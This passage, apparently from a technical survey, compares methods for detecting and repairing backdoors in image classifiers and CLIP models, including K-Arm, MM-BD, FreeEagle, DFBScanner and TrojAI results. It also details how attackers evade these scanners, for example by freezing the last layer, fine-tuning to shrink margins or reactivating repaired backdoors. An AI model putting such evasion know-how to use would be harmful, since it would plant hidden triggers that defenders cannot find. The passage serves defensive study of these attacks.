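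K-Arm does badly on backdoors that respond to a whole category of images. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes networks that learned to put an unrelated kind of picture into one of their classes. For example, a network might recognize trucks correctly but also label every flower "truck". The paper tests K-Arm on every pair of classes and scores it by the share of backdoors detected minus the share of clean networks flagged, so guessing would score zero.

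On 28 CIFAR-10 networks, half of them backdoored, K-Arm scored 0.36, equivalent to 68% accuracy. It scored 0 and −0.07 on CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, and 0 on each of three sets of networks for ten ImageNet classes. The researchers suggest that these backdoors have no small trigger to find, in which case a better schedule wouldn't help.

### An attack on the pre-screening

An attacker who knows about the pre-screening can try to remove the side effect it detects. Shen and colleagues simulated this by penalizing the square of the target label's logit on clean images from the source classes during training. They tested ten CIFAR-10 networks and increased the penalty's weight in steps.

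| Weight of penalty | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Target kept by pre-screening | Backdoor detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 92.9% | 80% | 70% |
| 100 | 65.5% | 92.6% | 50% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 35.4% | 0.0% | – | – |

The attack can reduce detection to 40%, but the network then loses 14.5 percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer would probably notice. Even without the penalty, these networks were only 80% accurate, well below the 90% or more usual for CIFAR-10, so the drop in accuracy could be different for a well-trained network.

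A more careful attacker might also evade the pre-screening with smaller drawbacks. The penalty in this test pushes the target label's logit towards zero on every source image, but evading the rule for universal backdoors only requires keeping that logit out of the top quarter on a little more than 35% of the clean images. A defender who suspects such an attack can switch off the pre-screening, but the scan then takes at least ten times as long. The search itself missed only about one more backdoor in ten at each of the two weights that reduced detection, and Shen and colleagues write that they don't know how an attacker would target the search or the scheduling.

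## Are there cheaper ways to single out the target label?

K-Arm spends little time on unpromising labels, but it still has to start a search for every label that its pre-screening keeps. A defender can avoid this by searching for a trigger without choosing a target label in advance, or by replacing the trigger search with a quicker measurement of each label. The second method identifies the suspicious label but doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

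### One search for all labels

A universal trigger makes a network's outputs alike. If every stamped image becomes an "airplane", the network gives nearly the same list of probabilities for all of them. Harikumar, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks*, therefore search for a patch that minimizes

$$\sum_{j\neq k} \big\|f(x'_j)-f(x'_k)\big\|_2 + \lambda|m|,$$

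where $f(x'_j)$ is the list of probabilities for stamped image $j$ and $m$ is the mask. The loss doesn't mention a target label, so one search is enough for any number of labels. The defender needs clean images but not their labels.

The scanner then stamps the recovered patch on the images and computes the entropy of the resulting labels, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of images that receive label $i$. The entropy is zero if all the images receive the same label. If a trigger works on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images and there are $N$ labels, the entropy is at most

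$$-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta\log_2\frac{\delta}{N-1}.$$

For a trigger with a given success rate, the entropy of the predicted labels is highest when the failures are spread evenly over the other labels. If the trigger works 99% of the time, this maximum is 0.11 bits with 10 labels and 0.13 bits with 43. The scanner flags any network whose entropy is below the maximum, so it doesn't have to compare labels with each other.

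Harikumar and colleagues tested 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks on each of GTSRB and CIFAR-10. The triggers were randomly coloured squares of 2×2 to 8×8 pixels. Entropy was at most 0.011 for the backdoored networks and at least 2.55 for the clean ones. Neural Cleanse also found all the backdoors, but its reported score on GTSRB implies that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean networks. The tested networks were small and only 67% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the test provides little evidence about larger ones. A strong natural trigger would also produce a low entropy and cause a false alarm.

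The single search took about two hours to scan ten GTSRB networks, compared with more than nine for Neural Cleanse. The speedup was far less than 43-fold, even though GTSRB has 43 labels, because the single search took about 12 minutes per network while Neural Cleanse took about 75 seconds per label. The speedup should grow with the number of labels.

The method would probably miss source-specific backdoors, since their triggers don't make images of different classes look alike to the network. Harikumar and colleagues left networks with several target labels for future work. BTI-DBF also avoids fixing a target label and can recover more kinds of trigger.

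### The widest margin for each label

Maximum-margin detection, which class subspace orthogonalization later improved, needs no clean images at all. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, compute for each label $c$ the largest lead that its logit can have over the runner-up:

$$r_c = \max_{x}\Big[z_c(x) - \max_{k\neq c} z_k(x)\Big].$$

Here $x$ can be any array of valid pixel values, including one that looks like noise. The search runs gradient ascent from each of 30 random arrays and keeps the largest margin it finds.

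The target label should have an unusually large margin because the same trigger appears in many training images, while real birds or trucks vary from image to image. The network overfits to the trigger, which raises the target label's logit and lowers the others.

A linear classifier shows part of the reason. Suppose its weights for label $k$ are $w_k$, and training puts the correct label of every image at least $\tau$ ahead of the others. For a clean image $x$ of class $s$, and the same image with a trigger $v$ added and the target label $t$, this means

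$$(w_s-w_t)^\top x \ge \tau \quad\text{and}\quad (w_t-w_s)^\top(x+v)\ge\tau.$$

Adding the two gives $(w_t-w_s)^\top v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger by itself puts the target label at least $2\tau$ ahead of the source label, twice the lead that training guarantees for an ordinary image. These are only lower bounds, so we need experiments to test whether the target label has the largest margin.

To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, MM-BD fits a Gamma distribution to all the other margins and computes the same kind of order-statistic p-value as the tests on trigger sizes. It flags the network if the p-value is below 0.05.

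On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected 90% to 100% of universal backdoors and 77% to 90% of source-specific ones, depending on the trigger. It doesn't have to search pairs of labels, because the target label's margin is large whatever the source class. It also detected all ten networks with warping triggers and eight of ten with input-aware triggers. The table compares its false alarms and running times with those of Neural Cleanse.

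| Dataset | Labels | Clean networks passed, Neural Cleanse | Clean networks passed, MM-BD | Seconds, Neural Cleanse | Seconds, MM-BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57% | 87% | 308 | 27 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 67% | 90% | 413 | 37 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 53% | 100% | 800 | 115 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 30% | 100% | 11,227 | 503 |

MM-BD still runs a separate optimization for each label, so its running time grows with the number of labels, but each optimization is quick. Its false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 13% instead of the intended 5%, partly because nine margins are too few to fit a distribution well. A clean network can also have one very large margin if its training set contains far more images of one class than of the others.

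An attacker who controls training can hide the large margin. Wang and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a backdoored network to shrink the target label's margin and enlarge the others. The network was still 88.75% accurate, its trigger worked 96% of the time, and MM-BD gave it a p-value of 0.34, which does not indicate a backdoor. The main drawback for the attacker was the time required. One pass through the training data took 642 minutes, while all 60 passes of ordinary training took 35 minutes.

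### Using the margin to find a trigger

The margin can also replace cross-entropy as the loss in a trigger search. *CLIP-Inspector* uses it to find a faint change $\delta$ that gives label $c$ to every image in a set $D$:

$$\min_\delta\; -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[z_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}z_k(x+\delta)\Big], \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

The margin loss pushes up the target label's logit and pushes down only that of its strongest competitor. If the target's logit is 2 and the other labels have logits of 5, 4 and 1, cross-entropy pushes the other three down with strengths of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.01, while the margin loss pushes down only the highest, with a strength of 1. Once the target's logit reaches 10, cross-entropy pushes it up with a strength of only 0.01, but the margin loss still pushes with a strength of 1.

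Maximizing the target's logit while ignoring the other logits works less well, because the logits of similar classes rise too. When Wang and colleagues maximized the logit for "plunger" in a clean TinyImageNet network, the logit for "drumstick" rose almost as high. In CLIP-Inspector's tests on four datasets, triggers recovered with the margin loss worked 91% of the time for the true target label, compared with 81% for cross-entropy and 78% for the logit alone. For other labels, triggers from all three losses worked only about 5% of the time.

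CLIP-Inspector is designed for prompt-tuned classifiers. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to new labels by training a small network that adjusts the text prompts, leaving CLIP's image and text encoders unchanged. Of 50 such classifiers, 40 of them with backdoors, CLIP-Inspector judged 47 correctly. It scanned 50 labels in less than an hour on one GPU, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for the mask-free search. It was faster partly because it stops after one pass through the images per label, while the other two methods made five.

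The method still searches every label separately. At the same speed, a scan of 1,000 labels could take up to 20 hours. The tests took less time because they covered at most 50 candidate labels, always including the true target. A defender who picked 50 of 1,000 labels at random would include the target only 5% of the time.

### Starting inside the network

A search over pixels has to run the whole network at every step. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FreeEagle*, skip the early layers and optimize activations near the middle of the network instead. For each label $c$, they look for activations $a_c$ that minimize

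$$\ell\big(c, B(a_c)\big) + 0.005\,\|a_c\|_2,$$

where $B$ is the rest of the network. The result is an artificial representation of the class, so the method needs no images.

FreeEagle then examines the small probabilities the network gives to wrong labels. If the network gives "airplane" an unusually high probability for the representations of several other classes, "airplane" is the suspected target. Each representation also serves as a possible source class, so $N$ optimizations cover all $N(N-1)$ source-target pairs. K-Arm's pre-screening looks for the same side effect on real images, whose features vary more in quality.

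To score a network, FreeEagle averages the probability $v_c$ that each label receives from the other classes' representations. With $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ as the quartiles of these averages, the score is

$$\frac{\max_c v_c-Q_3}{Q_3-Q_1}.$$

Cats and dogs can produce a high value in a clean network because they look alike. A weak backdoor may then add another high value and lower the score below normal. FreeEagle therefore flags scores far from a typical clean score in either direction.

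On GTSRB, FreeEagle detected 99% of universal patch backdoors and 89% of source-specific ones, while flagging 3% of clean networks. Neural Cleanse found all the universal backdoors but only 21% of the source-specific ones. FreeEagle did worse with fewer labels, finding 71% of source-specific patch backdoors on CIFAR-10. It took 81 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network and 1,058 seconds on a GTSRB one, while Neural Cleanse took 4,412 and 36,124 seconds.

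These results depend on thresholds that Fu and colleagues set separately for each combination of dataset and attack, using 30% of the networks. When one threshold had to cover every combination, FreeEagle detected 65% of the backdoors and flagged 4% of clean networks, compared with 28% and 5% for Neural Cleanse. FreeEagle needs no images, but choosing the threshold this way requires networks known to be clean or backdoored.

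### Reading only the last layer

Yu and colleagues don't run the network at all. Their scanner, DFBScanner, examines the weights and biases of the final layer. During training, a poisoned image with final-layer input $h$ changes the target label's weights $w_t$ according to the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_t} = (p_t-1)\,h.$$

Since $p_t$ is below 1, gradient descent adds a multiple of $h$ to the weights, and training on thousands of poisoned images can change them noticeably. Some networks end up with a high average weight for the target label, while others have a high bias or an unusual spread of weights. DFBScanner therefore uses up to 62 such measures. It averages them into a score for each label, compares the list of scores with that of clean networks, and flags the network if the two differ too much. The label with the highest score is the suspected target.

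Yu and colleagues compared scanners on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. The times exclude loading the network.

| Scanner | Backdoors detected | Clean networks flagged | Time, 10 labels | Time, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 58% | 14% | 383 seconds | over 24 hours |
| MM-BD | 39% | 21% | 16 seconds | 30 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 38% | 12% | 75 seconds | 30 minutes |
| Average weight only | 64% | 11% | 0.2 milliseconds | 0.4 milliseconds |
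| DFBScanner | 97% | 1% | 1.1 milliseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |

The paper reports a total of 45% for Neural Cleanse, but its figures for the four datasets add up to 58%. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner again detected 97% of the backdoors but flagged 4% of the clean networks.

MM-BD and FreeEagle did much worse here than in their original tests. The new networks covered more architectures and attacks, which may have exposed weaknesses that the earlier tests missed. DFBScanner also had an advantage, because Yu and colleagues chose its measures and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks with the same architectures, datasets and attacks as the test networks. It did almost as well when this set included only half of the attacks.

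The signal is also easy to remove. An attacker can train a clean network, freeze its last layer, and then train the backdoor into the earlier layers. This reduced detection to 12% on CIFAR-10 and 3% on GTSRB. Accuracy dropped by less than three percentage points, and the attack success rate dropped by eight or nine.

### When every label is a target

Like the anomaly index, MM-BD and FreeEagle compare labels with each other, so they need most labels to be clean. An attacker can make every label a target without poisoning much more data. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) describes an attack that can make a network assign an image any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, using a different trigger for each. "Universal" here refers to the target labels, not the source classes. The attacker poisons 0.15% of the training set (about 1,900 of ImageNet's 1.28 million images, or two per label), while most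 attacks on a single label need more than 0.1%. With so few examples, the network presumably learns a general rule connecting triggers to labels instead of memorizing 1,000 separate triggers. According to the paper, the attack withstands a comprehensive set of defences.

In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) made such triggers nearly invisible. They used a network that models relationships between classes to generate a faint change for each label. Poisoning as little as 0.16% of the images gave attack success rates of up to 91.3% on ImageNet, and the researchers report that the attack evades current defences.

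Wang and colleagues measured the margins in ten CIFAR-10 networks in which every label was the target of one other class, with a different patch for each pair. The margins were still larger than in clean networks. A threshold calibrated on clean networks separated the two groups almost perfectly. The area under the part of the ROC curve where the false-alarm rate is below 25% was 0.247, out of a maximum of 0.25. DFBScanner, which also compares networks with clean ones, flagged all 120 networks with all-to-all backdoors.

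A scanner can therefore sometimes detect backdoors even when every label has one, but the defender needs an outside standard of what is normal. Neither experiment tested 1,000 labels or the ImageNet attacks, which poison only a couple of images per label and may leave a weaker signal for each one.

### A suspect label or a trigger to test

MM-BD produces an image with a large margin, FreeEagle produces a set of activations, and DFBScanner produces a score. A defender can't stamp any of these on a new photograph to see whether the label changes.

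One compromise is to choose a label with a fast test and then search only that label for a trigger. On TinyImageNet, MM-BD takes 503 seconds and one Neural Cleanse search takes about 56 seconds, so the two together would take just over nine minutes, compared with three hours to search all 200 labels. But if the fast test picks the wrong label, the search will miss the backdoor.

Some repairs don't require recovering the trigger. Wang and colleagues capped the activation of each neuron at the lowest level that kept the network accurate on 20 clean images per class. This reduced the success rate of one universal patch backdoor from 99.9% to 1.8%, but a backdoor triggered by a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image still worked 99.5% of the time.

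A recovered trigger gives the defender something more specific to test, and CLIP-Inspector tests each one on images it didn't use in the search. A defender with labelled images can also retrain the classifier to ignore the trigger, which lowered the average attack success rate across backdoored classifiers from 84% to 6%. Retraining with random noise instead lowered it only to 53%, and retraining with a trigger recovered for the wrong label lowered it to 47%.

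## Is the recovered trigger the one the attacker planted, and does it matter?

A recovered trigger can work on nearly every image without resembling the one the attacker planted. Wang and colleagues compared recovered and planted triggers in their six backdoored networks, four made by poisoning the training data and two (Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark) by neuron hijacking.

### Success rate, appearance and neurons

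The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, slightly better than the planted ones, which worked on more than 97%. This is weak evidence that the two match, because the search keeps only triggers that work.

Appearance is a stricter test. In all six networks, the recovered trigger was smaller than the planted one. In the four poisoned networks, it was in the same place as the planted white square and looked roughly like it, though some pixels were missing and others had the wrong colour. In Trojan Square, it was less than a tenth of the size of the planted trigger, appeared elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like it.

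Wang and colleagues also checked whether the recovered and planted triggers excite the same neurons in the second-to-last layer. They ranked the neurons by how much a trigger changes their activations. The top 1% were enough to make the backdoor work, even with all the others set to zero. The table shows the average activation of these backdoor neurons and the overlap between the two triggers' top 1%. The overlap is the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either.

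| Network | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Planted trigger | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 270 | 304 | 0.89 |
| YouTube Face | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 | 0.58 |
| PubFig | 5.4 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Square | 2.1 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.2 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 0.12 |

Both groups have the same number of neurons, so an overlap of $J$ means they share $2J/(1+J)$ of their members. That share is between 74% and 94% in the poisoned networks. It is about 20% in the hijacked ones, where the recovered trigger excites the backdoor neurons about half as strongly as the planted one does.

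### Why the copy is smaller

The size penalty removes any pixel that the network doesn't need. Suppose the penalty's weight $\lambda$ is 0.01 and a planted patch of 16 pixels gives the target label a probability of 0.98. If removing four pixels lowers the probability to 0.97, the cross-entropy rises by 0.01 and the penalty falls by 0.04, so the smaller patch has the lower loss. The search keeps shrinking the patch until removing another pixel would raise the cross-entropy by more than it lowers the penalty, or until the success rate drops below 99%.

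In ordinary poisoning, every poisoned training image contains the whole square trigger. The network can therefore learn to recognize the square from part of it, which leaves many pixels that can be removed without disabling the backdoor. Wang and colleagues add that the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so the most effective trigger may differ slightly from the planted one.

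They attribute the larger mismatch in the hijacked networks to retraining. Retraining a network around a few chosen neurons also affects other neurons, so a wider range of triggers can activate the backdoor. The search returns the smallest of these triggers, which may have little in common with the attacker's patch.

### Filtering, pruning and retraining

A defender can use the recovered trigger to block suspicious images. Wang and colleagues' filter rejects an image if it activates the backdoor neurons above a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each poisoned network, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two hijacked ones.

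Pruning removes the backdoor neurons by setting their outputs to zero. The defender starts with the neurons that respond most to the recovered trigger and stops when that trigger no longer works. On GTSRB, 1% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer were enough to activate the backdoor, but about 30% had to be pruned because many lower-ranked neurons could also carry the signal. The planted trigger's success rate fell to nearly zero, and accuracy fell by five percentage points. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, cutting the planted trigger's success rate to below 1% in all four poisoned networks while reducing accuracy by less than 0.8%.

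In the Trojan Square model, pruning 30% of the neurons lowered the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender can test only the recovered trigger, and might well conclude that the repair had worked.

The third method retrains the network to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training images (all of them for PubFig), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these and kept the correct labels. The retraining needed only one pass through the images. For comparison, they repeated it with the planted trigger and with no trigger. The table shows how often the planted trigger worked afterwards.

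| Network | Before | Retrained with recovered trigger | With planted trigger | With clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 93.4% |
| GTSRB | 97.4% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 95.7% |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 95.1% |
| PubFig | 97.0% | 6.1% | 1.4% | 93.3% |
| Trojan Square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Trojan Square, where the recovered trigger was a poor copy of the planted one, retraining with it reduced the planted trigger's success rate to 3.7%, compared with 87.3% after pruning. Retraining on clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9%, so the copy contributed little. The four poisoned networks did need a trigger to be repaired, but their recovered triggers were close to the planted ones. None of the six networks therefore shows what happens when the repair needs a trigger and the defender has only a poor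 copy.

Qiao and colleagues' experiments come closer to that case. They ran the search ten times for each planted trigger and retrained the network on the single trigger each run found. In the worst cases, the planted trigger still worked about half the time after retraining, and the recovered trigger looked little like it. Retraining on the planted trigger itself reduced its average success rate to 2.4%, and retraining on the family of triggers they generated reduced it to 3.4%.

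### When the copy has nothing to do with the backdoor

Sometimes the search finds a natural trigger instead of the planted one. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes a CLIP model with a backdoor triggered by a faint wave pattern. The recovered patch made this model predict "television" every time, but it had the same effect on the original, clean CLIP. The real target was "banana". The researchers identified it by comparing the two models' logits and looking for the label whose logits had shifted most, but few defenders have the clean original to compare with.

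A defender can at least check whether the recovered trigger is compact enough to be useful. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) run a Neural Cleanse-style search several times and keep the smallest mask. If it is compact, they retrain on correctly labeled images stamped with the recovered trigger, changing only a small set of added weights. If the mask is large and diffuse, they assume the real trigger covers the whole image and the search has not captured it, so they briefly retrain on clean images instead.

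### The case for precise recovery

Sun and colleagues, who developed Isolate Trigger, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how closely a recovered trigger matches the planted one. In six tests of their method, they measured the average difference in pixel values between the two triggers and compared it with the planted trigger's success rate after retraining.

| Dataset and trigger | Pixel difference | Success rate after repair |
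|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two patches | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| MNIST, one patch | 0.005 | 0.10% |
| GTSRB, patch | 0.022 | 0.13% |
| PubFig, square over the face | 0.071 | 0.22% |
| MNIST, stripes | 0.229 | 2.17% |
| GTSRB, stripes | 0.290 | 2.60% |

The rows rank in the same order in both columns, but each row is a different attack. Stripes that cover the whole image may be harder both to copy and to remove, so the poor copy may not have caused the poorer repair. A better test would be to repair the same network with copies of different quality, as Qiao and colleagues did. The practical differences are small, since even the worst repair cut the attack's success rate to 2.6%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that quite dissimilar triggers can repair a network, and that even random images can bring the success rate below 30% if the defender knows the target label.

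Isolate Trigger's evidence on detection is mixed. Its more precise second stage raised the share of poisoned classes found from 83% to 98% for the patch on GTSRB, and from 93% to 99% for the two patches on MNIST. In the other five tests, the share changed by at most two percentage points.

Their results show that a recovered trigger's success rate is a poor measure of how closely it matches the planted one. For the square over the face, the triggers from Neural Cleanse and Isolate Trigger each caused errors on 99% of images, but the Neural Cleanse trigger was more than twice as far from the planted trigger in pixel values as the Isolate Trigger one.

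### Other triggers for the same backdoor

Even a perfect copy may not be enough if other triggers also activate the backdoor. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed that people can construct such triggers by hand. The researchers smoothed the classifier much as SmoothInv does, but used a network to remove the noise from each copy of the image. They then searched for large changes to the image that fool the smoothed classifier. In backdoored networks, these changes contained conspicuous patches of colour. A person cropped a patch, or filled a 30×30 square with its colour, and used the result as a trigger.

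On an ImageNet network with five classes, the best of these triggers worked on 89.2% of images, while the planted trigger, which looked very different, worked on 72.6%. The same procedure on clean networks produced patches that caused few errors. In a user study on TrojAI networks, five volunteers who were new to backdoors made triggers that worked 97% of the time on backdoored networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. The ImageNet tests mainly covered networks with two or five classes, and all the planted triggers were patches.

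Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, explain alternative triggers by a backdoor region in feature space. As before, let $A$ compute a network's inner activations and let $B$ turn them into a label. The region for target label $t$ is

$$R_t = \{a : B(a) = t\}.$$

Many different images can produce activations in this region, so many changes to an image can have the same effect as the planted trigger. Taken literally, though, the definition also covers the activations of every real airplane when "airplane" is the target. To single out the backdoor, Abad and colleagues therefore compute the direction in which the planted trigger moves the activations. With $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ as the average activations of images with and without the trigger, the direction is

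$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}.$$

In a test on 100 images in a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor, moving the activations along the direction $d$ by 60% of the distance that the real trigger covers raised the target label's average probability from 7% to about 90%. Moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100%.

To find an alternative trigger for an image $x$, they look for an altered image $x'$ that maximizes

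$$-\ell\big(t, f(x')\big) + \beta\,\langle A(x'), d\rangle, \qquad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \tfrac{32}{255}.$$

The first term favours the target label, and the second favours activations further along the backdoor direction. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded on 92% to 100% of images, depending on the attack and the architecture.

Abad and colleagues then repaired CIFAR-10 networks in two ways and repeated the search. The repair from BAN retrains the network under noise, while neural attention distillation (NAD) trains it to imitate a clean network's inner responses. The table shows how often each kind of trigger worked after the repairs. Random guessing would give 10%.

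| Backdoor | Planted, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Planted, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 12% | 81% | 9% | 63% |
| Blended picture | 9% | 87% | 8% | 79% |
| Warp | 9% | 82% | 10% | 68% |
| Input-aware trigger | 21% | 74% | 10% | 85% |

Retraining on the alternative triggers didn't help much either. For patches, blended pictures and warps on CIFAR-10, the triggers used in the retraining still worked 96% to 99% of the time.

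These results are less conclusive than they look. The search computes a separate change for each image, so an alternative trigger is hard to distinguish from an ordinary adversarial example, which also works on clean networks. In the network with a patch backdoor, a standard adversarial search that ignored the backdoor direction reached the target label on 98% of images, with pixel changes a quarter as large. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers have no effect on clean networks, but they don't report running their search on one. They point out that the triggers they found follow the backdoor direction more closely than standard adversarial changes do. However, moving along that direction raises the target label's score, so any change that produces the label probably follows it to some extent.

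*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) provides better evidence that backdoors survive repair. It measures how similarly the backdoor neurons respond to triggered images before and after a repair, on a scale where a clean network scores 0 and the unrepaired network scores 1. Repaired networks still scored high even when the planted trigger almost never worked. The attacker could make the trigger work again by adding the same tiny change to it in every image. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that attackers can exploit the backdoor features that remain after a repair.

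### Do the two positions conflict?

Sun and colleagues and Abad and colleagues mostly ask different questions about repair. Sun and colleagues ask whether the planted trigger still works afterward, and a precise copy of it plausibly helps to disable it. Abad and colleagues ask whether anything else still produces the target label, and even having the exact trigger can't guarantee that nothing does. When they retrained networks on the planted trigger itself, its success rate fell to about the level of random guessing for every attack except the input-aware one, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

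Abad and colleagues disagree with Sun and colleagues about detection. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender doesn't need the exact trigger, only some change that activates the backdoor region. This fits the hijacked networks, which Neural Cleanse flagged correctly using triggers that looked nothing like the planted ones. But a defender also has to know that the change uses the backdoor and not a natural feature, such as the target person's face. Abad and colleagues' test for this uses a direction $d$ computed from the planted trigger, and a defender doesn't have that trigger. Sun and colleagues' concern about precision is therefore justified when a search tends to return faces, although detection depends on which features the recovered trigger activates, not on how closely its pixels match the planted one.

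How good a repair has to be depends on the attacker. An attacker who has only a printed sticker can do nothing once the network ignores it. One who can run searches on the repaired network may find another trigger, but could also look for adversarial examples in a network that never had a backdoor. Researchers would have to run the same search on both networks to show that the repaired one is more vulnerable.

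## How often are these scanners right on models they have not seen?

Most accuracy figures so far come from the people who invented the scanner being tested or a rival one. The TrojAI competition is the main exception, because NIST withheld the test networks and ran the scanners itself.

### Scores on hidden networks

The table gives the ROC-AUC in the image-classification rounds. Reese and colleagues list inversion results from three teams, at Purdue University, SRI International and Indiana University. The K-Arm column comes from Shen and colleagues, who were on the Purdue team, so the two columns are not independent evidence.

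| Round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (June 2020) | 0.91 | – | – | 0.91 |
| 2 (August 2020) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 (December 2020) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 4 (February 2021) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 11 (September 2022) | – | 0.86 | – | – |

K-Arm scored 0.89 to 0.91 on the training networks and did as well on the hidden ones. It ranked first in rounds 1 and 3 and second in rounds 2 and 4, and it met the pass mark in every round except round 2. It took 201 to 290 seconds per network. Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four rounds, so it has no score.

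Indiana's results show how much performance depends on the scanner. In round 2, its scanner had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times that of a scanner that always outputs a probability of 0.5, so it must have assigned high probability to the wrong answer for many networks.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies logistic regression to a model's weights. This method scored 0.99 in round 11 but 0.52 in a 2023 object-detection round, where Purdue's inversion scored 0.93. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is faster and works best on smaller models when the defender has known clean and backdoored models to learn from, but that inversion was arguably more successful as models grew.

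The hidden networks were new to the scanners, but NIST drew them from the same distribution as the training networks. Reese and colleagues tested scanners on less familiar networks by running submissions from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the networks of the other two rounds. Some of the Purdue team's round 4 submissions also did well on round 2 and passably on round 3. SRI's round 4 submissions did not do well on either, and another team's round 3 scanner did well only on round 3.

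Some scanners also overfit to the training networks. In round 4, three early Purdue submissions did very well on the training set but poorly on the hidden one. The next submission did worse on the training set but better on the hidden one, and passed the round. Reese and colleagues found no sign that teams had tuned their scanners to the test set through repeated submissions, since results on a second withheld set were not much worse.

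### What a score of 0.91 means for a buyer

ROC-AUC measures how well a scanner ranks many networks, but someone who has downloaded one network needs to know how likely an alarm is to be correct. That also depends on the threshold and on how common backdoors are.

The detection rate at each threshold can be estimated by assuming that the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow normal distributions with the same spread. An ROC-AUC of 0.91 then puts the two averages 1.90 standard deviations apart. If the threshold is $z$ standard deviations above the clean average, the detection rate is

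$$\Phi(1.90 - z),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A false-alarm rate of 10% corresponds to $z = 1.28$, which gives a detection rate of 73%. Now suppose that 100 out of 10,000 networks have a backdoor.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean networks flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85% | 85 | 1,980 | 4% |
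| 10% | 73% | 73 | 990 | 7% |
| 5% | 60% | 60 | 495 | 11% |
| 1% | 33% | 33 | 99 | 25% |

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, about 13 of every 14 flagged networks are clean. In TrojAI, where roughly half the networks had backdoors, 88% of the networks the same scanner flagged would be backdoored. The estimate assumes a normal distribution, but it is close to the measured result for ABS combined with Ex-Ray, which flagged 10.5% of clean networks and detected 73% of backdoored ones on patch triggers in round 4's training set.

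A pass is more reassuring, though mainly because backdoors are rare in this example. Of the 8,937 networks that pass at the 10% setting, 27 have a backdoor, so a pass lowers the probability from 1% to 0.3%.

The buyer could run a second scanner on the flagged networks. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 35% of the networks flagged by both would have a backdoor. Real scanners probably share some mistakes, because a strong natural trigger can mislead more than one of them. Combining scanners still seems to help. Reese and colleagues trained a model to combine each team's best submission. Compared with the best single submission, its cross-entropy was lower in round 3 (0.204 versus 0.300) and round 4 (0.228 versus 0.322), but slightly higher in round 2 (0.334 versus 0.324). Training such a model requires networks already known to be clean or backdoored.

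### What makes a backdoor detectable?

The Indiana team argues that a backdoor is easier to detect when the task a network learns with the backdoor is further from its normal task. They treat each task as a probability distribution over images and labels, and define the distance $d$ as the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event.

Let $B$ be the set of images on which the trigger works, $A(B)$ the same images with the trigger added, and $P$ the probability of an image in the normal task. Three further quantities matter:

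- $\beta$ is the weight that the backdoor task gives to triggered images, relative to the clean images they came from.
- $\kappa = P(B)/P(A(B))$ is large if triggered images hardly ever occur naturally.
- $\Delta$ measures how much the backdoor changes the labels of triggered images.

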